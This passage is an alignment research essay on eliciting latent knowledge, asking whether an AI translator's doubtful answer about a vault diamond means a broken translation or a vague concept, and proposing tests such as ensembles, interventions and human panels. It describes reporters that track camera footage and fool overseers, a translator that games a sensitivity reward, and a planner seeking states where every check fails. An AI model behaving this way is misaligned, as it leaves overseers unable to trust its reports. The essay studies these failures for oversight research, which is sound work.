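The best reply is that epistemicists can still draw the distinction. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, describes two ways a true statement could easily have been false. "Jack is bald" could have been false because Jack had more hair, or because people used "bald" for a slightly more demanding standard while Jack's scalp stayed the same. Vagueness prevents knowledge in the second way. An owner who watches replayed footage may be wrong because the vault could have been empty, whereas the owner with the log can go wrong only over what "same" means. A detector built by an epistemicist would still separate these two cases, but it would label the second "nobody can learn the answer" instead of "no answer".

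The detector would also have to recognise boundaries that people haven't learned yet. The Encyclopedia's example is a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each test settles some cases that the last one left open. Murder inquiries once stalled when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. It makes sense to keep investigating in both examples, but not in the case of the rebuilt diamond, whether or not the diamond has a hidden boundary.

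A very capable AI might know far more than any person about how people use a word, but to find the hidden boundaries it would also need the rule that leads from usage to a boundary. In an objection presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, Diana Raffman argues that nobody could recognise the correct rule, because the only way to check it is to see whether it gives the correct boundaries. If an AI announced the exact day on which childhood ends, no one could confirm it, and no one could have written a training label that rewarded it for choosing the right day. So even an epistemicist should distrust a translator that answers confidently in borderline cases.

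Epistemicism makes more difference to decisions. Armstrong's method can mix several readings of a goal, but if the concept is indeterminate, it is unclear what giving a reading a weight of one half measures. An epistemicist can say it measures the probability that the reading is correct. Suppose childhood ends somewhere within a span of 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. Someone 250 days into the span is then still a child with probability 0.75, and an AI could use that number like any other probability. But no evidence could correct the assumption that the days are equally likely. Hartry Field goes further and denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold of old age.

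The teletransporter case makes the fear easier to understand. For Parfit, a traveller who knows all the events has no further fact to learn. On the epistemicist view, there is a hidden fact about whether the trip is fatal, and the traveller has good reason to worry about it.

In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr argues that ignorance doesn't explain why people hesitate over borderline cases. Asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", people don't want to say yes or no, and Dorr thinks someone who knew every relevant fact wouldn't want to either. By contrast, people hesitate to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy only because they lack facts. An epistemicist will reply that someone who knew every relevant fact would know where "pretty full" begins. No experiment could decide between these views, which is a reason not to make a detector depend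 on which one is right.

Williamson's explanation also suits some concepts better than others. The candidate boundaries for "child" lie days apart, so a small change in usage could plausibly select a different one. But the two candidates for Newton's "mass" differ by a quarter at 0.6 of light speed. An epistemicist would have to say that Newtonians' habits of speech happened to pick out one of these quantities, although nothing they said or did seems to favour either one.

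### When the world settles the meaning

Hidden boundaries are less mysterious if the world draws them. Sider's rule, on which a word means whichever candidate best combines fit with use and naturalness, develops an idea of David Lewis's. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, illustrate the idea with two properties: being negatively charged, and being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis would call the first much more natural. People who had never tested a spoon could have used a word in a way that fits both properties, and it would still refer to charge. (The author of *Lewis on magnetism* argues that this was never Lewis's considered view, but the idea can be right whoever held it.)

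If naturalness breaks most ties between candidates, few concepts are indeterminate, and when a detector finds no trustworthy answer, a faulty translator is usually the more likely explanation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some sceptics think that people who rank properties by naturalness are projecting their own concerns onto the world. If so, an AI with different concerns might rank them differently, and naturalness couldn't ensure that the AI means what people mean.

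The alignment researcher John Wentworth has looked for a replacement that doesn't depend on anyone's concerns, and *The Pointers Problem* explains why one is needed. People care about things they infer rather than observe. For example, they want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy to them. Their values therefore depend on latent variables, the unobserved quantities in their own world models. Some latent variables match nothing outside the model. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, it is unclear what an AI trying to help them should do.

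An AI that uses the person's world model may predict the world badly, but the variables that the person cares about may not exist in the AI's own model. Some of those variables surely do exist there. Even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because examining one tree provides information about others. The pointers problem is to work out which latent variables correspond to something in the world or in another world model, and what they correspond to.

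### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, identify variables for which a translation is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, and the two variables may look nothing alike. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

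- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For example, suppose someone secretly picks one of two dice and rolls it twice. The red die has only 1s, 2s and 3s, and the blue die only 4s, 5s and 6s, with each number on two faces. "Which die it is" is a natural latent over the two rolls because Alice can identify the die from either roll, and once she knows the die, knowing the first roll doesn't help her predict the second.

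Bob may never have thought about dice, but he needs some variable to explain why low rolls follow low rolls. The two rolls must be independent once that variable is known, so it must contain any information they share. Each roll reveals the die, so Bob's variable must determine the die too. Alice can therefore always translate Bob's variable into hers.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use the first roll, X₁, as his variable, because once he knows X₁, learning X₂ can't add anything to what he knows about it. Alice can then recover her variable from his only if the first roll alone determines it. The same argument applies to the second roll, so her variable must be redundant.

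The result holds approximately when the conditions do, though the guarantee can weaken quickly. Suppose the blue die has 3s, 4s and 5s instead. One roll in three is then a 3, which gives no information about which die was rolled, so the average uncertainty left after a roll is a third of a bit. The theorem adds the errors for both rolls, so it guarantees a translation only to within two thirds of a bit, out of the one bit needed to identify the die.

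Larger observations usually do better. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Whichever side comes up more often in one batch will almost always do so in the other, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines this majority result to within about 0.12 bits. Their model case from physics is temperature, because any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium reveals the temperature of the whole, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

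### How much indeterminacy is left

Children provide the best evidence that such structure is common. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* that because a child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, the child must have narrowed the possible meanings to very few before hearing it. If a child sees images made of a million bits, and a word could stand for any way of sorting those images into yes and no, then learning one word would take 2^1,000,000 examples.

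Lorell also ran a small test on measurements of about 150 iris flowers, using a standard clustering program to sort them into groups twice from different starting points. The group labels carried 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's labels left 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so about 86% of the information carried over. But both runs used the same four measurements of each flower, and two minds with different senses might not agree on what to measure.

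If most human words refer to natural latents, an AI that predicts the same things will contain their meanings in some form. Indeterminacy would then be rare outside empty concepts like "ghost", and a missing answer would nearly always mean the translation was broken. However, this conclusion does not follow as easily as it seems.

The theorem measures agreement on average, so rare states barely count. Suppose Alice's and Bob's yes-or-no variables differ in only one state in a million. Knowing one then leaves at most about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the other, which would count as nearly perfect agreement. Yet the rebuilt diamond and the copied traveller could both be among the states where the variables differ. Open texture likewise combines agreement throughout E, the set of states people have met, with possible disagreement outside it.

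The theorem also assumes that both parties make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory, as long as the old theory correctly predicted the relevant parts of the world. Newton's theory predicts correctly at everyday speeds but not at 0.6 of light speed, so the guarantee doesn't apply at speeds where Field's two candidates differ noticeably. The theory of natural latents is therefore compatible with Field's argument.

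Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, and it is unclear how many of the concepts people care about are natural latents. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026), someone learning the theory complains that its examples are mostly gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely "friendship", "loyalty", "beauty" or "goodness". The proposed remedy is a fixed list of test cases that includes oranges, a ball called Bluey, a dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness.

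The readers' suggestions show why the harder cases matter. One reader worried that chairs have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them, which unifies them differently from dogs or an ideal gas. Another proposed "honesty" and asked about ant traps, which fool ants into carrying poison home as food. People don't usually call a trap's owner dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as conversation partners. If so, whether an AI could be dishonest to people might depend on whether it counts as their conversation partner, which the behaviour itself would not determine.

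Individuals raise another difficulty. For the rebuilt diamond, let X₁ be the stone in the evening and X₂ the stone in the morning. The natural latent includes the arrangement of the atoms, which can be learned from either X₁ or X₂, but not unbroken existence, because neither shows whether a diamond existed at 3 a.m. This seems to favour the same-atoms sharpening. But in the traveller's case, the same reasoning leads to a pattern shared by the person on Earth and both arrivals. That pattern may help to explain why each arrival seems to be the traveller, but it gives no basis for choosing between them.

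Critics of this optimism add that the structure an observer finds depends on scale. An observer can estimate the temperature of helium gas only to within about 26% from ten atoms, but to about one part in 200 million from a cubic millimetre. An observer who worked with a few atoms at a time might never need a concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into observations. Wentworth is usually willing to assume that all minds share a notion of what is near what in space and time, but that notion does not determine how large a chunk to study.

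Shared data may also explain why AI systems resemble each other and people. They learn from photographs, text and code that people made at a human scale, so their agreement may reflect the data more than the world. This is partly reassuring for a translator, since an AI trained on human records is likely to represent diamonds and dogs. But those records describe states that people have encountered, and they are weakest on the states on which a concept's sharpenings disagree.

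So the theory gives good reason to suspect the translator first when a question is about a diamond's location or a gas's temperature, but much less reason when the question is about honesty or whether an individual has survived.

### Rival translations

Quine held that any language has indefinitely many translation manuals that are equally adequate but incompatible, and that no fact determines which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applied this to one's own language too. Since past usage of "the same person" fits both a bodily and a psychological reading, speakers can't tell by introspection which one they mean. John Locke thought that a prince and a cobbler who woke up with each other's memories had switched bodies, while his opponents replied that they had switched psychologies. On Quine's view, no fact could settle their dispute.

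That argument supports the idea of indeterminate concepts, but it threatens the idea of broken translation because Quine applied it to everything, including claims about thefts. Suppose one manual translates a state of the AI's world model as "the diamond is gone" and an equally good one translates it as "the diamond is there". Calling a translator broken would then mean only that it disagrees with the manual we happened to choose.

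How much this threatens the distinction between the two problems depends on where the manuals disagree. One manual might translate a variable as "a diamond is on the pedestal", and another as "a stage in the history of a diamond is on the pedestal", with matching changes to words like "same" and "still". If both give the same yes or no answer to every question, the owner doesn't need to choose between them. If two manuals agree throughout E but differ over the rebuilt diamond, they are the same thing as sharpenings. To show that whether a translation is broken depends on the choice of manual, Quine's followers need an acceptable manual that gives the wrong answer about an ordinary theft.

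One complaint about ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) is that the answers people give during training are the only evidence of what their words mean. A reporter can therefore score well by finding an interpretation of the AI's world model that makes those answers true. For example, it could take "the diamond" to mean the pattern of light that the camera records. If a thief took the diamond but the camera still showed it, "the diamond is on the pedestal" would be true under that interpretation. A rule that the reporter must report honestly wouldn't help, because the reporter already consults the AI's world model and never contradicts it.

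Such dictionaries are easy to find. Suppose people label 20 episodes yes or no, and the AI's world model is in a different state in each. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of labels, and every pattern has a function from states to answers that produces it. More generally, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded from arguments of this kind that there is no single way to "glue" words to the things they stand for, as the course handout *Putnam's paradox* (2025) puts it.

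The reply is that a translation can be tested on causes and predictions, as well as on whether it matches people's answers. A reporter that uses the light dictionary fails the same intervention test as the human simulator, because removing the diamond from the AI's world model doesn't change the reporter's answer. The dictionary also gets predictions wrong, because it translates "diamond" as a pattern of light, which doesn't press on a scale or scratch glass.

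Natural latents make this reply more precise. Wentworth and Lorell aim to overcome Quine's problem, which arises because models that predict the same observations can have completely different internal structures. Suppose a scale and a laser monitor the pedestal, and each alone is enough to reveal whether the diamond is there. If their readings have nothing else in common, the diamond's presence is a natural latent over them. Any rival model that explains why the two instruments agree must contain a variable that determines whether the diamond is present. The camera's pattern of light can't be that variable, because it stays the same after the theft while both readings change.

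Only the choice of labels remains. A manual that swaps "there" and "gone" is still consistent with the theorem, because the theorem doesn't determine which value gets which name. One labelled episode rules that manual out. So human labels that seemed too weak to fix a translation by themselves can be enough once the structure has reduced the options to two.

Putnam replied that if reference depends on causes, something must make a particular causal chain the right one, and people can reinterpret the word "cause" like any other. This would be a serious objection if researchers could only add "the diamond causes the reading" to the sentences that the reporter has to make true. But they can also change the AI's internal state and see what the reporter returns. The result restricts which dictionaries they can accept, however anyone interprets the word "cause".

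These constraints still leave some freedom. Sutter and colleagues found spurious translations that pass tests of this kind, and researchers can try only some of the possible changes. No scale or laser measures honesty, and two instruments that agree on where a stone is do not show whether it is the stone the owner locked up.

We can therefore accept part of Quine's point and keep the distinction, as long as the set C contains only readings that fit how people use a word and pass every causal and predictive test. A translator that contradicts every reading in C is broken, whichever manual we choose. Disagreement among the readings in C still counts as indeterminacy, at least until someone finds a better test. That qualification matters because people can give up too soon. According to the Encyclopedia, many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of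 heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. Israel Scheffler, a colleague of Quine's, concluded that nobody should ever close an inquiry by appealing to meaning.

That goes too far for an owner who has to decide today what to tell the insurer. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) offers a more practical response to the lack of a single correct description, proposing that people determine which lasting objects a situation contains while the AI infers the events that happen to them. People are given the first task because they are accountable for the result, not because machines are incapable of it. With the rebuilt diamond, the AI would report what the machine did to the atoms overnight, and the owner would decide whether the pedestal had held one diamond or two.

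## Tests that could tell the two apart

When asked whether the diamond is still there, a translator may return the same confident "yes" after an ordinary night, after a theft hidden by replayed footage, and after a night in which a machine took the diamond apart and rebuilt it. The owner can decide whether a rebuilt diamond is the same diamond, but only after learning that it was rebuilt. Researchers therefore need some other sign of whether the translation is broken or the concept is indeterminate. Five tests could provide one, though each can mislead when used alone.

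### Comparing translators

The easiest test is to train several translators on the same labelled episodes, keep those that get every episode right, and compare their answers in the new state. *probly* (2026), which benchmarks such methods, trains ten copies of a model from different random starting weights and averages their predictions.

Suppose each translator gives a probability p that the answer is yes. The uncertainty in that answer, called its entropy, is

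H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, the entropy of the averaged answer has two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each translator + disagreement between translators

If half the translators give a probability of 0.02 and half give 0.98, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each translator's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of about 0.14 bits (0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029), so disagreement accounts for the other 0.86 bits. If every translator gives 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement.

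| Translators' answers | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average within translators (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 0.02, half give 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| All give 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Nine give 0.98, one gives 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| All give 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

Disagreement between translators may indicate a broken translation, and a shared 0.5 may indicate an indeterminate concept. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the disagreement term as uncertainty that is reducible in principle. That fits the theft, where some translators track the diamond's location and others track the footage, because more labelled thefts would eliminate the translators that track the footage. A shared 0.5 fits a concept like "child" if the training data contained many teenagers and labellers split evenly on them.

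The reading fails for the rebuilt diamond. The training episodes are all clear, so a translator that has learned the same-atoms sharpening and one that has learned unbroken existence both fit them perfectly. In the new state one gives 0.98 and the other 0.02, a disagreement of 0.86 bits, the same as after the theft. More clear episodes wouldn't reduce it. So disagreement shows that the clear cases leave the answer open, but it doesn't show why. A shared 0.5 is no more reliable as a sign, since translators also give it for a coin that has landed where the AI has no information about it.

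### Intervening on the AI's model

Some of the translators that disagree may have no support in the AI's world model, and researchers can look for these by changing values inside the model. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines. Researchers run the model on an ordinary night, but replace the value of the part that supposedly records the diamond's presence with the value it had during a theft. If that part does record the diamond's presence, the model should now predict that a scale under the pedestal will read zero. The score is the share of such swaps in which the AI's model and the human model give the same result.

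In the theft case, translators that track the footage fail the intervention test and those that track the diamond's location pass, so the disagreement disappears once researchers discard the ones that fail. In the case of the rebuilt diamond, translators on both sides can pass, because each responds to what its own sharpening of the concept requires. One changes its answer when researchers swap in different atoms, and the other does so when they delete the night's dismantling from the model. Disagreement that survives the intervention test is therefore much better evidence of indeterminacy than disagreement alone.

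Passing the test isn't proof, because a translator that tracks footage would also pass if the human concept were "the camera shows a diamond". The test shows what a translator tracks, but people still have to judge whether they could have meant that.

An intervention can also expose a loosely specified concept directly, because the intervention's effect then depends on how it is carried out. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who think that cholesterol causes heart disease and don't know that LDL cholesterol causes it while HDL cholesterol prevents it. A diet can bring total cholesterol to "medium" in two ways. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Medium cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, although every patient's total cholesterol has a definite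 value.

A clinical trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If half the patients happened to follow each diet, their average risk would be 0.45, close to the population risk of 0.484 calculated from the example's numbers, and the researchers might conclude that cholesterol hardly matters. To detect the problem, they would have to make the same nominal change in several ways and compare the results. In a variant where the risk depends only on total cholesterol, both diets give 0.3 and the question has an answer, but the diets still affect another disease differently.

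The probe from the discussion of Newtonian mass allows a similar test. Suppose a one-kilogram probe is at rest in the AI's model, and the instruction is to raise its "mass" to 1.25 kilograms. One way is to add 250 grams of metal, which leaves the probe where it is. Another is to accelerate it to 0.6 of light speed, which puts it about 180,000 kilometres away a second later. A Newtonian who sees both results will realise that the instruction was incomplete.

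### When an intervention misleads

A translator can pass a test without being trustworthy if researchers may use any mathematical function to connect a network to a human model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, such functions can match any network to any algorithm. They also obtained a perfect score from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

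Allowing only linear functions makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The spurious matches that Sutter and colleagues found in real models used only linear functions. In the vault, such a match might link a record of the time of day to the predicted scale reading, even though the record has no effect on the prediction. Swapping a daytime value for a night-time one would then seem to make the diamond vanish.

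A failed test can also mislead, because a sound translator may fail on an internal state that the network would never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions often push a network's states outside their natural range, which can be harmless or harmful.

A test should check that a translator's answers change in the right direction when researchers alter the AI's model, not only that they change. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding translators simply for being sensitive to such changes, but found that a bad translator could cheat by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would change whenever researchers altered the model, but the changes would be arbitrary.

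### Features that have come apart

Model splintering, in which features that used to go together separate, occurs with both faults, so it helps to ask which features have separated. In every labelled episode with the diamond in place, the camera shows a diamond, the scale registers its weight, the atoms are those the owner locked up, and the stone has existed without a break. After the theft, the footage doesn't match the scale reading. Someone who hears this will usually treat the footage as only a sign of the diamond, so the question of whether the diamond is there still has an answer. After the rebuilding, having the original atoms and having existed without a break no longer go together, and the owner may have cared about both without ever having to choose between them.

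In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show how to find such a separation inside a network. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of the three statements is true half the time. At one early point, the network seemed to represent the final answer, but only about 78% of swaps matched. Grouping the inputs by which swaps succeeded showed that the network had computed only C at that point. C equals the final answer whenever "A and B" is false, so a translator that read C as the answer would be right on seven eighths of random inputs and make all its mistakes in the quarter where "A and B" is true.

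This is a broken translation, since the formula has an answer for every input. Researchers know that only because they wrote the formula. If they had seen two features diverge in a network that used an unfamiliar human concept, they would have had to ask people which feature mattered.

The same method can map the inputs on which a translation holds. Li and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, lists of ten similar events, such as someone filling a cup with beer, and asked it who had done what. The hypothesis that the model finds an event by its position in the list held for the first three events and the last, but failed for those in the middle. A classifier that used the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis worked, and 98% of swaps among those inputs matched its predictions. A classifier that used only position reached 90%. So a network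 may contain a better marker of where a translation holds than any that people would think of, though the new inputs were of the same kind as the old ones.

Irrelevant features separate too, however, so the test can show an informed panel what to consider but can't replace the panel's judgment.

### Asking an informed panel

If the translator is broken and the concept is definite, people who know all the relevant facts should agree with each other and contradict the translator. If the concept is indeterminate, they should disagree, hesitate, or say that the answer depends on what one means.

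A split is more informative if the panel then answers sharpened questions. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) reports such an experiment, in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another. On ambiguous sentences their agreement was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers rewrote the sentences to make each meaning explicit, agreement rose to 0.67. On average, 93.7% of participants accepted all the genuine meanings of a sentence, so most could see readings other than their own.

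For the rebuilt diamond, the panel would first judge whether the stone is the original, then whether its atoms and their arrangement are the same and whether it has existed without a break. If the members disagree on the first question but agree on the other two, they understand the facts and disagree about what counts as "the original". If they also disagree on the more precise questions, they probably lack information or have misunderstood the description.

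Panels can split for other reasons. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) notes that pooling many judgments removes occasional, independent slips but not biases that the judges share. A truly ambiguous case would be unclear even to an expert. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) adds context where an item lacks it and arranges a discussion where the judges have different perspectives. In the most uncertain tenth of cases on two tasks, uncertainty from missing context fell by 21.4% and 25.7%, and disagreement fell by 22.2% and 11.2%.

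Neither agreement nor continued disagreement after a discussion has a single meaning, though. The discussions in *Judgment Sieve* aim to produce a guideline for similar future cases, and a panel that writes one for rebuilt diamonds may simply have chosen a sharpening. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues found in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* that whether discussion resolves a case depends partly on how much people disagreed at first and why. It therefore makes sense to record the members' verdicts and reasons before they talk, and to check whether anyone changed their mind because of a fact they had missed.

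Disagreement between people also doesn't show that any one of them is drawn to both answers. David Rose and colleagues argued from a large cross-cultural study that the ship of Theseus is a genuine puzzle, because people feel drawn to two conflicting answers. Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus*, replied that the study provides no evidence either way. According to *Two Ships of Theseus*, their objection is that the data show sharp disagreement between readers but no indecision within them. A panel might similarly contain two groups, each with its own definite concept of "the same diamond". Asking every member whether the opposite answer would be an acceptable use of the words helps to tell this case from one in which individual members are drawn to both answers.

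### Changing the order and the wording

Wilson's islanders would have been unanimous whichever way they first met an aircraft, and Williams's two descriptions can lead one person to opposite verdicts. Both cases suggest using at least two panels that hear the same facts in different orders. One panel would first hear that the vault contained only loose atoms at 3 a.m., while the other would first hear that the stone on the pedestal matches the owner's atom for atom.

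The order in which the panels learn the facts should make little difference if the question has a definite answer, but if it doesn't, the first fact may determine how people sharpen the concept. Order can also sway people on questions that do have answers, so the panels need a control question, such as whether there was a diamond in the vault at 3 a.m. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of one panel and 75% of the other call the stone the original, while 2% and 5% answer yes to the control question. The gap is 45 points on the first question and 3 on the control, which leaves 42 points that general suggestibility doesn't explain.

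Each panel can then read the other's version. If the verdicts converge, the version each panel read first probably made it overlook something. If the verdicts still differ even though everyone understands both versions, the case for indeterminacy is stronger. Researchers also need to shuffle the order of the cases because, as *In Search of Ambiguity* notes, people's interpretation of their instructions changes as they work. A verdict that stays the same in every order still doesn't prove the concept is definite, since both versions may trigger the same habit.

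Route dependence in an AI's answers, such as a change of answer when the wording changes, is more likely to mean that the translator is broken, whereas among well-informed people it points towards an indeterminate concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting a language model to judge claims without giving it human labels. One task was to judge which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. When the prompt added that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution shifted most of them by less than 2. The maths problems all had definite answers, so the drop came from the methods picking up agreement instead of correctness, not from an indeterminate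 concept.

### The panel depends on a translation

The main limit of the panel test is that someone has to describe the state, and the description comes from the AI's world model. It is itself a translation. If that translation is broken, the panel's verdict can be wrong in several ways:

- **A false consensus.** A thief has taken the diamond, but the description comes from a translator that tracks the footage and states that the diamond stayed on its pedestal all night. Every member answers yes.
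- **A false split.** A thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. The translator describes this as a gradual change of material in an object that kept its shape. The members start debating identity, although all of them would call the diamond stolen if they knew what had happened.
- **A hidden split.** A machine has rebuilt the diamond, but the description leaves out the dismantling. The members agree that it is the original because they have no reason to doubt it.

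Better assistants may not remove the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider giving people AI assistants that explain the world to them honestly, but object that teaching people everything the vault's AI knows could take far more computing power than training that AI did. Their example is an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through physics nobody has discovered, and both the assistants and the panel would miss it.

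One of the remaining partial checks is to describe the state in plain physical terms, such as what was where, how much it weighed and when it moved. This description doesn't use the disputed concept, so the panel can apply the concept itself. Many of its statements also imply readings on instruments that people already trust. For example, "At 3 a.m. no object heavier than a milligram was on the pedestal" is easier to check than "the diamond was temporarily absent".

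Physical terms have limits too. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, so the panel needs a summary, and whoever writes it decides what is relevant. A physical word can also be indeterminate, as "mass" is when a Newtonian uses it. The AI may not think in anything like physical terms, either. Christiano and colleagues find it useful to contrast everyday objects with atoms, but they worry most about messy models that people couldn't describe neatly at any level.

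Another test is whether the panel can use the description to predict measurements it hasn't seen. If the AI predicts that an alarm will sound and the panel, after reading the description, has no idea why it would, the description is missing something. Researchers can also stage episodes in which a person operates the vault and tries to deceive the observers, then compare the AI's description with what the operator knows. These staged episodes only cover tricks that a person can devise.

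Researchers can also present pairs of nearly identical episodes in which the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other. A translator that describes the tampering only in the obvious episode is probably predicting what people will notice. Christiano and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to penalise bad translators in training, but warn that a translator could learn to give consistent descriptions without giving true ones. The comparison is safer as a test on episodes that were not used in training.

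### Two silent failures

The panel test fails quietly when its description is wrong, and the comparison of translators can fail quietly in two ways.

The translators may all share an error. If they all track the footage, they will all give 0.98 after the theft. The total uncertainty is then 0.14 bits and the disagreement is zero, the same as on an ordinary night. Adding more translators won't help if the training favours the same mistake each time. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that even training with the right incentives can destroy the disagreement that the comparison relies on.

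Canavan and colleagues found an error of this kind across quite different methods. They used political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political stance. When they asked about accuracy, the answers from nearly every method matched the stance labels better than the accuracy labels. The exception combined many readings of the model's internal activity, an approach that helped on some of their tasks but not reliably.

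Training may also teach every translator the same convention for an indeterminate case. Suppose the people who labelled the episodes were told to count a repaired object as the same object if its material was unchanged. Every translator might extend this rule to the rebuilt diamond and give 0.98. The translators would have the facts about the vault right, but their answer to whether it is the same diamond would come from a labelling rule that nobody had told the owner about.

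A model can also settle on a convention that nobody chose. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which ideally would have received scores midway between true and false. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. Equal confidence on both kinds of claim would give about 50%, and none of the methods that lacked labels for these claims reached 60%. A blog post about the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that one method, which reuses a model's own answers as examples, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Several translators trained in this way could agree perfectly on questions that have no agreed answer. (The model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024.)

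### Running the tests together

Comparing translators can't distinguish the two silent failures, but the other tests can. An intervention exposes a shared error, because the translators' answers don't change when researchers remove the diamond from the AI's model. Translators that share a convention such as the same-atoms rule do track the atoms, so an intervention doesn't expose it. Only the separated features and the panels show that another reading was available.

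The figures in this table are invented to show what each case might look like. The question is whether the owner's original diamond is on the pedestal, and the panels receive an accurate physical description.

| Test | Theft, translators differ | Theft, translators share an error | Rebuilt diamond, translators differ | Rebuilt diamond, translators share a convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between translators | 0.86 bits | 0 bits | 0.86 bits | 0 bits |
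| Interventions with the expected effect | 96% for those that track location, 9% for those that track footage | 9% | 95% for same atoms, 94% for unbroken existence | 95% for same atoms |
| Features that have separated | Footage and weight | Footage and weight | Same atoms and unbroken existence | Same atoms and unbroken existence |
| Panel members who answer yes | 2% | 3% | 52% | 55% |
| Gap between panels that hear the facts in opposite orders, minus the control | 1 point | 2 points | 42 points | 39 points |
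| Likely diagnosis | Some translations are broken | All translations are broken | The concept is indeterminate | The concept is indeterminate and a convention hides it |

If the panels' description had come from a translator that tracks footage, nearly everyone would have answered yes in all four columns, and the order of the facts would have made little difference. Only the interventions and the separated features would have revealed a problem. So if a panel's answers conflict strongly with the intervention results, that is a reason to check the description before drawing any conclusion about the concept.

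Researchers can compare translators and check features in every state, but panels are too slow for that. Convening panels only where the translators disagree would miss both silent failures, so some of the quiet states need a full examination too. If one quiet state in 1,000 hides a failure, 20,000 quiet states contain about 20 failures, and examining a random 5% of the states should find about one of them. Random sampling is poor protection against a planner, which searches for plans that get good answers and may land on states where every translator is wrong. Researchers should also run all five tests on the plan it finally selects.

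Passing several tests provides less assurance if one mistake can affect them all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people who wrongly treat related research results as independent will be overconfident when they combine them into an overall safety assessment. Suppose three tests each miss a broken translation 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in 1,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in 10 if a single error in the translation makes them always miss it together.

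## Experiments on separating a model's ignorance from an ambiguous question

Most of the evidence on whether such tests work in trained systems comes from blurry photographs, disputed labels and questions with several correct answers. These cases resemble indeterminate concepts but aren't examples of them. People who disagree about a blurry photograph of an animal usually lack information, since a sharper photograph would show whether it was a cat. Unlike a question with several correct answers, the question about the rebuilt diamond has no correct answer until someone decides what "the same diamond" means.

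*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes two cases closer to indeterminate concepts, namely ambiguous words such as "harmful", which can mean physical or reputational harm, and vague words such as "tall". Both occur in everyday speech, so researchers can collect thousands of examples. But if the ways of making a concept precise first disagree in a situation nobody has encountered, researchers have no examples of that disagreement to collect.

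### Ignorance and spread

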